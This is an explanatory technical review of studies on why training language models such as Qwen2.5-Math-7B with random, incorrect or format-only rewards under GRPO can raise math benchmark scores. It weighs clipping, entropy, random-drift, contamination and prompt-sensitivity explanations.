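Unlike a random reward, an incorrect-label reward depends on what the model writes, so it can favor some kinds of response over others. Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses about how this could improve accuracy. The first is that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so responses that match them may contain mostly correct reasoning. The second is that the reward works partly like a format reward, because a rollout can match a label only if the verifier can find an answer in it.

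A response can describe the right method and still give a wrong answer. In one of the paper's sample responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is asked for 999 in base six, which is 4343. It correctly describes repeated division by 6 but answers 4323. If 4323 were the label, GRPO would reinforce the right method along with the error.

It would also penalize rollouts that used the method without the slip, so the hypothesis works only if there are enough worse responses to compare with. Suppose six of 16 rollouts make the slip and give 4323, three avoid it and give 4343, and seven ramble without reaching an answer. The six get an advantage of +1.29 each and the other ten get −0.77. The advantages of the nine rollouts that use the method sum to +5.4, and those of the seven that ramble sum to −5.4. The update makes the wrong answer more likely on this question, but it also makes orderly working more likely,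 which the model can use on other questions.

According to the slides by Shao and colleagues, a few of the "incorrect" labels were variants of the correct answer that the answer-extraction software had failed to recognize. Rewarding those would be ordinary training, which may help explain the result. The slides don't give the number of such labels.

The results only partly fit the format hypothesis. After 150 steps, the incorrect-label run was just 2 points ahead of the format run, as expected if the two rewards work similarly. By step 300 it was 10 points ahead, because its accuracy held steady while the format run's fell. Rewarding a match with a plausible answer seems to preserve something that rewarding a box alone does not. This could be the nearly correct reasoning described in the other hypothesis, but Shao and colleagues did not measure how close the labels were to the correct answers.

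### Differences between model families

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models with the same settings: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, and four Llama models from Meta. The table covers the models whose starting accuracy and results the paper describes most fully, and shows which rewards clearly improved their scores on mathematics benchmarks.

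| Model | MATH-500 before training | Rewards that clearly helped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | all five |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | all five, random more slowly |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | all except random |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | all except random |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | ground truth |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | ground truth |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | ground truth and majority vote |

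For the Llama and OLMo2 models, accuracy under spurious rewards mostly stayed flat or fell. Ground-truth rewards raised the accuracy of both OLMo2 models, so unsuitable training settings do not explain the lack of improvement.

The study's most surprising result, that random rewards can improve a model, was clear only in two closely related Qwen models that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. Incorrect labels clearly helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random rewards did not.

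Models from the same family tended to respond similarly to the rewards, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data. They suspect that training brings out habits each model already has, such as the Qwen2.5-Math models' habit of working in Python code. Smaller models gained less from spurious rewards, and they suggest this is because larger models retain more from pretraining that the rewards can bring out.

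Models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning had little room to improve. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved very little with any reward, including the ground truth. A Llama model trained with the Tülu 3 recipe made small gains on MATH-500 with ground-truth rewards. This would be expected if spurious rewards produce some of the same improvements as ordinary reinforcement learning, because models that already have those improvements would gain less from spurious rewards.

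Shao and colleagues found the same differences between model families when they tested two published methods that need few or no correct answers. One was the single-question method, and the other trains on unlabeled test questions, with the model's own majority answers as labels. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Small choices in the setup also mattered. In their run of the single-question method, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the model released by the method's developers scored 71.2%. The developers' training objective included a term that Shao and colleagues left out. A reward that fails on a model under one set of settings may still work under another.

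Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include spurious rewards as controls. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points, the reward's content may have had little to do with the gain, because rewards assigned at random can produce a similar one.

### Later experiments

Newer experiments have found gains from spurious rewards in more models, though not consistently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with incorrect rewards and found substantial gains across six benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B stayed at low accuracy, as they had in the original study. The paper attributes the difference to contamination, with a weaker effect in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

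Chen and colleagues disagree that the effect is limited to Qwen-Math models. They report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so the Llama result is stronger evidence that the effect extends to other families. But some of their models were distilled (trained on the outputs of a stronger model), whereas the original study used ordinary base and instruction-tuned Llama models. Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH-500, so their results don't show whether the gains carry over to newer questions.

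Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that training with GRPO or PPO on random rewards could considerably raise or lower a model's reasoning scores. Shao and colleagues, however, saw consistent gains when they repeated their standard random-reward run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several random seeds. Gupta and Joshi note that studies in this debate differ in their prompts, clipping and models, which makes such conflicts hard to resolve.

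*Probe with Participation Trophies* shows how much the outcome can vary between runs of the same experiment. The experiment used two intermediate versions of OLMo2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective text. Each version generated a set of rollouts in advance, and these were assigned random rewards. Both versions were then trained on both sets, with 16 runs per combination, and tested on synthetic arithmetic problems.

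| Version trained | Source of the rollouts | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | itself | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | mid-training version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | itself | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |
| Mid-training | pretraining version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |

The mid-training version gained an average of 13.7 points on its own rollouts, so random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family. Leaked benchmark answers probably don't explain the gain, because the researchers generated the test problems themselves. The problems are much easier than those in MATH-500, which may be one reason Shao and colleagues saw no such gain in OLMo2.

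The run that reached 80% was atypical. It accounted for 66.5 of the roughly 72 points gained across the 16 runs in its row, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. A researcher who ran the experiment only once would most likely have concluded that random rewards do nothing, but could by chance have reported a 66.5-point gain.

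## Explanations from the update rule

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far updates can move a token's probability. They offered this as a conjecture in 2025 and present it as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

Format and incorrect-label rewards don't need this explanation, because they depend on what a response contains.

### Why the average push is zero

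Random rewards give every rollout an expected advantage of zero at any reward probability, not only for fair coin flips. This is because all the rollouts in a group have the same expected advantage, and the advantages in the group sum to zero.

If the model makes one update from freshly sampled rollouts, the expected push on a token $y_t$ that follows the text $h_t$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)] = 0.$$

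The expectation splits into a product because the reward doesn't depend on the text.

The parameters still move in a single run, because the run gets one particular sequence of coin flips. The pushes add up like the steps of a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Shao and colleagues' main runs made eight updates in each of 300 training steps, or 2,400 updates, so chance alone would move the parameters about 49 times as far as one update does. Accuracy could rise or fall along the way.

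Random pushes that cancel on average can also change the model's average behavior, because probabilities don't change linearly with the parameters. Suppose a model uses some method in 20% of its responses, and a random push moves the log-odds of that method up or down by 1. The share becomes 40% or 8%, which averages 24%. For a method that starts at 65%, the average falls to 62%, so in both cases noise alone shifts the average toward the less common behavior.

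### What clipping adds

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. Shao and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts at a time and used 128 of them for each update. The first update starts from the same parameters that wrote the rollouts, but the later ones start from parameters that have since changed. GRPO tracks the change for each token with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

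where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the rollouts. For each token, training then maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. Shao and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

If the advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so the gradient becomes zero. Below 0.8 the gradient remains, because it moves the token's probability back toward its old value. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero below 0.8 and remains above 1.2.

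Averaged over random rewards, positive advantages contribute $m = P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A \mid A>0]$ to the mean advantage. The mean is zero, so negative advantages contribute $-m$. With fair coin flips and 16 rollouts, $m$ is about 0.48.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Push if $A > 0$ | Push if $A < 0$ | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | $A\nabla\rho$ | none | $+m\nabla\rho$ |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | $A\nabla\rho$ | $A\nabla\rho$ | 0 |
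| Above 1.2 | none | $A\nabla\rho$ | $-m\nabla\rho$ |

The positive and negative pushes on a token's probability cancel while that probability stays within the limits. If it rises or falls past them, the remaining push moves it back toward its old value.

This averaging assumes that a token's ratio is independent of the sign of its advantage. That is reasonable if each rollout is used in only one update, because any change in the ratio then comes from updates on other questions. If training reuses the same rollouts repeatedly, most tokens with ratios above 1.2 reached that level because their own advantage was positive. Clipping then stops pushing these ratios up, but little pulls them back down.

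The derivation does not explain why accuracy would rise. Clipping keeps the model close to the version that generated the current batch, and the updated model then becomes the reference for the next batch. Clipping can change behavior in a consistent direction only if it affects some tokens differently from others.

### Likely and unlikely tokens

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favors tokens that were already likely, because its limits are proportional to the old probability. If the upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012.

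| Old probability | Upper limit | Lower limit | Change in log-odds to reach upper limit | Change in log-odds to reach lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.08 (unreachable) | 0.72 | – | −1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 | +0.18 | −0.23 |

Clipping can therefore raise the probability of the likely token but never lower it, while it can do either to the unlikely token. Shao and colleagues conclude that random-reward training concentrates probability on behaviors the model already has. This raises accuracy only if those behaviors work well, as the researchers believe reasoning in Python does for Qwen2.5-Math.

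The extra room for likely tokens doesn't by itself mean that their probabilities rise. A token with probability 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 but can lose 0.18 before it reaches the lower limit of 0.72. The upward pull begins only below that limit, so it can help the token recover but can't raise its probability above where it started.

The limits on unlikely tokens provide a better argument. They allow a token's probability to rise or fall by 20%, and a 20% rise is a smaller change on the log-odds scale than a 20% fall. If random updates move log-odds up and down equally often, unlikely tokens will cross the upper limit more often than the lower one, and the average update will lower their probability. Most of the probability they lose goes to the likely tokens.

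Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the effect on policy entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. In one version of their result, a small update with random rewards changes the entropy $H$ at a given point in the text by an amount proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H).$$

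Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that the next token lies beyond the lower or upper limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the average values of $-\log \pi$ for those tokens. The entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log \pi$ over all tokens. If the tokens beyond the limits are rarer than average, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

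For example, suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.56, while $-\log \pi$ is 4.6 for each unlikely token. When one of these unlikely tokens crosses the upper limit, clipping lowers the entropy. Park and colleagues stress that the result depends on most of the probability being on a few tokens, which is typical of pretrained language models. Their derivation also gives every token in every context its own parameter, whereas a real model shares parameters across tokens and contexts.

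Lower entropy improves accuracy under the further assumption that the model's most common answer is already correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. Squaring these shares and rescaling them to sum to one lowers entropy by shifting probability toward the most common answer, and the right answer's share rises to 69%. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and two wrong answers 40% and 30% of the time, the same operation lowers the right answer's share to 26%.

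### Training without clipping

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and prevented clipping in three ways. They deleted the clipping term from the code, used all 1,024 rollouts in a single update, or sampled only 128 rollouts at a time. The last two setups make one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never applies.

With clipping, the model's average token probability rose, it used Python more often, and accuracy improved by about 21 points. Without clipping, average token probability stayed roughly constant, and none of the three setups reproduced the gain within 650 steps.

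Repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave a less clear result. The clipped runs improved consistently. The runs without the clipping term were extremely unstable, though some reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a steady range.

These last runs are a weak control because they also made only one-eighth as many updates per step. Their 650 steps included as many updates as about 81 steps of an ordinary run, so a random walk or any other slow process had less time to change the model. Deleting the clipping term is a better comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same. The results suggest that clipping makes the gains more dependable, but some unclipped runs also succeeded, so a model can gain without it.

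### Comparing training algorithms

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms to test the algorithm's role. RLoo multiplies the gradient for each response by that response's reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. It doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation, and its expected update is the gradient of the average reward. REBEL adjusts the model so that, for each pair of responses, the difference in their log-probability changes matches the difference in their rewards. PPO and GRPO both use clipping.

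RLOO and REBEL improved the model's accuracy with correct rewards, but accuracy stayed flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO produced large changes in no consistent direction. For example, GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Random rewards also make an unbiased algorithm drift by chance, but the flat runs show that this drift can be too small to visibly affect accuracy. The inconsistent GRPO runs count against the theory that clipping brings out Qwen's accurate habits, since that theory predicts accuracy to rise with most seeds.

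The comparison also doesn't show that clipping alone caused the movement. Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. PPO and GRPO also allow several updates from one batch, which lets the model move further from the version that generated the rollouts.

Oertell and colleagues then ran an experiment without language, using a two-armed bandit, a standard test in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options gave the same reward on average. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not drift toward either option, but GRPO drifted toward whichever one it was more likely to choose at the start.

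This supports one part of the clipping theory, that GRPO can amplify existing preferences without an informative reward. It can't show that the effect is large enough to matter in a language model, where a response contains hundreds of choices and the updates on one question also change the answers to others.

### The case against clipping

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything. In their random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens and affected about 0.1% on average. From that rate they derived that the average absolute size of the raw training signal (the sum of $\rho A$ over a response) is at least 17.15 times that of the correction made by the upper clipping limit.

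The bound compares sizes but ignores direction, which weakens the conclusion. Under random rewards, the raw signal points in random directions and tends to cancel out, while a bias from clipping would keep pointing the same way. Suppose each update adds noise of size 17 in a random direction and a steady correction of size 1. After $n$ updates, the noise typically has size $17\sqrt{n}$ and the correction has size $n$, so the two are equal after 289 updates. The main runs of Shao and colleagues made 2,400 updates. This calculation may overstate the effect of clipping, since 17 is a lower bound and the correction may not always point the same way, but it shows that a ratio of 17 to 1 doesn't rule out an effect.

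The training runs are stronger evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains. When Chen and colleagues removed clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on MATH-500, and some runs with clipping got worse. They also tried stricter clipping, with six runs each at $\varepsilon$ = 0.15 and 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% accuracy however strict the clipping was. Stricter clipping mainly reduced the variation among the runs that improved. If clipping caused the gains, changing its strength should have changed the outcome more.

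Clipping does matter for stability. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy dropped sharply.

The gain that Shao and colleagues found at a reward probability of 0.001 is also hard to explain by clipping. At that probability, all rollouts in almost every group get the same reward, so clipping has no effect on those groups. Averaged over all the rollouts, $m$ falls from 0.48 to about 0.004. The optimizer can scale up a small update, but it scales up the noise along with the effect of clipping.

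### Entropy and accuracy

Chen and colleagues agree with Park and colleagues that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Chen and colleagues trace the rise in entropy to how uneven the model's distribution over responses is. Their calculation includes second-order effects, through which random updates can change entropy even when they average to zero. For a model with two possible responses, random updates without clipping lower the expected entropy if the likelier response has a probability of up to 0.824, and raise it if the probability is higher. The researchers estimated that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's distribution was uneven enough for entropy to rise on 358 of 500 training questions.

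Park and colleagues describe falling entropy as the consistent driver of training with random rewards, but Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could improve whether entropy fell or rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME contests, clipping lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without a meaningful gain. Without clipping, entropy rose, and accuracy improved in some runs and fell in others.

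These results show that lower entropy doesn't always mean higher accuracy, but concentrating on common answers could still help on questions where those answers are usually right. Chen and colleagues interpret their results similarly. On easy questions, a strong model already puts most of its probability on correct responses, so concentrating it further can help, but on hard questions the same process can reinforce mistakes. Falling entropy can't explain the unclipped runs, however, in which accuracy and entropy rose together.

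### Why stronger models might gain

Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation for why some models benefit from random rewards. They start from the signal that an accurate reward would give. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_c$ correct ones, add up each correct rollout's reward minus the group's average reward. With accurate rewards, the total is

$$n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right).$$

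Random rewards reduce this total by leaving some correct rollouts unrewarded and rewarding some wrong ones. Chen and colleagues call the reduction "damage" and calculate its average as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

When more than half the rollouts are correct, the damage shrinks as the model gets better, and a smaller share of it comes from groups where rewarded mistakes outnumber unrewarded correct answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to improve.

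The two formulas are equal, however, so the average damage cancels the entire signal:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Signal from accurate rewards | Average damage from random rewards | Average signal left | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

A strong model loses little because an accurate reward would have taught it little on those questions. The formula is also symmetric, so the average damage is the same for a model with 4 correct rollouts out of 16 as for one with 12. The account describes how much signal random rewards destroy, but it doesn't explain why a model would improve.

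The last column helps explain why accuracy fluctuates more in some runs than in others. The randomness in the signal is greatest when half the rollouts are correct, and Chen and colleagues observed that accuracy fluctuated more in models that started near 50% than in models near 70%. A run that happens to reach high accuracy would then tend to stay there, as Shao and colleagues also observed.

Even so, chance drift alone would produce losses as well as gains. If average accuracy across runs stayed at its starting value of 49.4%, and half the runs ended at 70%, the other half would have to average about 29%. Drift with no preferred direction therefore can't explain the consistent gains in Shao and colleagues' clipped runs.

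The experiments broadly support the link between a model's strength and its improvement. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained from random rewards, whereas ordinary Llama models had declined in the original study. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved less than the 7B version. On the AIME training questions, QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama made steady early gains, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. But distillation gives a model new habits as well as higher accuracy, and these comparisons can't separate their effects. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also found that two versions of one model gained different amounts from identical rollouts and rewards, so the number of correct rollouts can't explain the difference.

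### Differences between the studies

All three studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, but with different settings. Chen and colleagues list several of the differences from Oertell and colleagues' setup.

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000001 |
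| Stated batch size | 64 questions, 128 rollouts per update | 128 | 64 |
| GRPO with clipping | consistent gains | gains in some runs | gains or losses |
| Without clipping | unstable, occasional gains | frequent gains | flat (RLoo and REBEL) |

The learning rate sets the size of each update. At one-fifth the rate, a steady bias needs about five times as many updates to move the model equally far, and a random walk needs about 25 times as many. The lower rate could explain why RLoo and REBEL showed no visible drift, but it makes the large changes under PPO and GRPO more surprising, because smaller updates should also push fewer tokens past the clipping limits.

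Oertell and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the model's context window. Under this limit, training reinforces only the opening of a long solution, which may favor different behavior.

The two studies may also have used different batch sizes. Chen and colleagues state that they matched Shao and colleagues' settings apart from the prompt, including a batch size of 128. In Shao and colleagues' setup, 128 is the number of rollouts in one update. If Chen and colleagues meant 128 questions, their batches were twice as large and they may have made a different number of updates per batch. That would affect clipping, because the ratios start at 1 in each batch and move further from it with every update.

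The prompt is a less convincing explanation than Chen and colleagues suggest. They say Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the default Qwen system prompt that Shao and colleagues list contains that instruction. Small differences in wording or placement could still matter, since Qwen2.5-Math is unusually sensitive to its prompt.

Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. If a run were equally likely to improve or get worse, three runs would all improve 12.5% of the time, and six would all improve 1.6% of the time. With only a few seeds, an erratic method can look reliable, or a modest average gain can be missed. A decisive test would need many seeds per setting, with the same number of rollouts per update and the same number of updates whether clipping is on or off.

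## Explanations from measurement

Clipping and random drift are explanations of how training changes the model, but a MATH-500 score can also rise with little improvement in reasoning. Pretraining may have included the test questions, so that the model only gets better at recalling them. The score before training may also have understated what the model could already do.

### Completing a question from its opening words

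*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination by giving a model the first 60% of a problem, letting it continue, and counting how often it reproduces the missing 40% word for word. The paper also checks whether the continuation contains the correct answer. The model always generates its most probable next token, so the results don't depend on lucky sampling.

The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the base model Llama-3.1-8B. MinervaMath has 272 quantitative reasoning problems. The version of LiveMathBench used here has 100 problems and came out in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

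| Benchmark | Qwen completes the question | Llama completes the question | Qwen's accuracy, whole question | Accuracy, first 60% | Accuracy, first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
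| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Qwen's pretraining text almost certainly contained many of the MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 questions. Llama's results show that a model rarely completes a question exactly without having seen it, though some endings are easy to predict. On AIME 2024, Qwen solved four of the 30 problems whether it was given the full text or only the first 40%.

The test is weaker evidence that the model remembers the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is given the words "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". It completes the question, about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$-th power, then works through the cases and correctly answers 7. It could have recalled the question but worked out the answer.

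A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0% of the problems, but the post-trained version completed only 5.8%. Post-training evidently makes a model less likely to continue a question, even if pretraining included it.

### Newly generated arithmetic

To avoid contamination altogether, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. The program takes whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines them using random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five operations, and separately on 700 with ten, and kept 300 problems of each kind for testing.

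With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave no reliable improvement. An inverted reward, which favors wrong answers over right ones, made performance collapse. Random and incorrect rewards produced some small, unsteady gains on the five-step problems, but these faded on the ten-step ones. The researchers attribute the gains to the model learning the answer format.

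The correct reward in this experiment was not the usual 1 or 0. Many answers are long decimals that the model almost never matches exactly, so a binary reward made training unstable. The researchers replaced it with a graded reward. For a model's answer $a$ and a true answer $b$, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error.

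One of the paper's sample problems shows how lenient this can be:

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.0004.$$

The complicated middle term is only about −0.0004. A model that skips it and adds $45^2$ to $81^2$ does one of the five operations, gets 8586, and earns a reward of 0.9998. An answer that is 10% too low still earns 0.45. A rising reward may therefore partly reflect better estimates.

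The experiment's graded reward gives the model far more information than the binary check, which had failed on these problems. The researchers conclude that only correct rewards improve reasoning on clean problems, but their result supports this only for correct rewards that also measure how close an answer is to the right one. A binary reward that accepted small rounding errors would have made a fairer comparison.

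The change matters less for the random rewards, which ignore the answer anyway. Their failure on RandomCalculation is evidence that the MATH-500 gains don't carry over to every kind of mathematics. But besides being new, these problems require long, exact calculation and leave no choice of method, so getting better at choosing methods would do little to raise a model's score. The researchers' claim to have ruled out Qwen's general mathematical ability as the explanation therefore goes too far. A better test would train the model on ordinary competition problems and compare its scores on old and new problems of similar difficulty.

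They also compared each model's responses before and after training. On MATH-500, the overlap in wording was 0.601 with random rewards and 0.555 with correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ten-step arithmetic, the figures were 0.251 and 0.193. They interpreted the higher overlap on MATH-500 as recall. But random rewards also led to more overlap than correct rewards on the clean arithmetic problems, and a standard solution to a familiar type of problem would vary less than a long calculation even without recall.

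Contamination also can't explain every gain from random rewards. A version of OLMo2 improved on synthetic arithmetic in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, and Chen and colleagues found gains in a distilled Llama model. Even where a model has memorized answers, contamination alone doesn't explain why random rewards bring them out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes this step to clipping, so its explanation has the same weaknesses as the clipping theory.

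### Searching for recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looked for signs of recall in a model's internal computation. It first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Over 150 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards, the model's perplexity on correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo2, both rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

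The researchers conclude that the model was forming a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, but the pattern has a simpler explanation. RLVR updates the model only on its responses, so nothing in the reward preserves its ability to predict the text of questions. Any training that makes correct answers more likely also lowers their perplexity. The researchers tracked only the run with incorrect rewards, so the paper doesn't show whether ground-truth training produces the same pattern.

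They then tried to locate the shortcut. A token's internal state passes through 28 layers in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately and may store facts. The researchers used five techniques:

- Patching copies activations from the trained model into the untrained one to see how much accuracy this restores. Copying MLP activations restored more than copying attention, and the effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.
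- A replacement test swaps part of an MLP's weights for uninformative values and measures how far the model's predictions shift. For two of the three parts, the shift was largest around layers 21 and 22.
- The logit lens converts a middle layer's state into next-token probabilities, as if it were the last layer. On a question whose answer is 4, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promoted the token "4".
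- Neural differential equations treat the changes from layer to layer as a continuous path. The paths of supposedly recalled and supposedly reasoned answers separated fastest at layers 18 to 20.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal states. It told the two groups apart best at layer 20.

The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the signal. To test this, they restored the original MLP weights in parts of the trained model. The table shows accuracy on questions they classified as leaked.

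| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 to their untrained weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. These layers contribute to the gain but don't produce it alone. When only layers 18 to 22 kept their trained weights, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, slightly below the untrained model.

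A more serious problem is that the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which also happens when a model learns to solve a question or to format its answer. On MinervaMath, for example, Qwen could complete only one of the 272 questions when given the first 60% of each, so there is little sign that it had memorized the benchmark. Yet restoring layers 18 to 20 had an even larger effect there than on MATH-500.

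The untrained model's 78% on MATH-500 is also odd, since these are supposed to be questions it got wrong. It must have answered most of them correctly when the researchers tested it again. Many of the original failures may therefore have come from prompting or sampling, which would make the model's starting score too low.

The researchers also intervened on the model directly, scaling the activity of ten MLP neurons up or down in one layer at a time. They picked neurons that were highly active and associated with the correct answer. At layer 18, the scaling raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. The same intervention had no systematic effect on clean problems. But the results for all 28 layers differ in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a sample of about 40 questions, and several other layers show swings just as large.

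A more selective version uses a probe at layer 19 to decide when to suppress the neurons. It intervened on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. It never intervened on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. These results are the paper's best evidence that some gains depend on a specific mechanism, but 85% of the new correct answers stayed correct.

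LiveMathBench was the control for all these tests because it is too new to have leaked into the model's training data. Its accuracy also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute these gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Both would also raise MATH-500 scores, so recall probably explains only part of the gain there.

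The evidence is weaker in newer models. Qwen3-8B could also complete MATH-500 questions, but patching didn't show the same peak in the middle layers, and training changed its recall less.

### Starting scores under better prompts

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay on seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning for language models, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with official figures or standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, and in several the trained model scored worse than the untrained model in those official figures or standardized evaluations. They suggested that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce the same gains without training.

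Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to how a question is presented. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, it scored 72.2% on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the fixed text that presents a question as part of a dialogue. With the template, it scored 50.6%, close to Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4%. The model had not been trained on dialogues, so the template was unfamiliar. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which had been trained on them, scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it.

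Shao and colleagues found the same sensitivity themselves. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a "spurious prompt" that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, to about 68.8%. This gain is almost as large as the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards.

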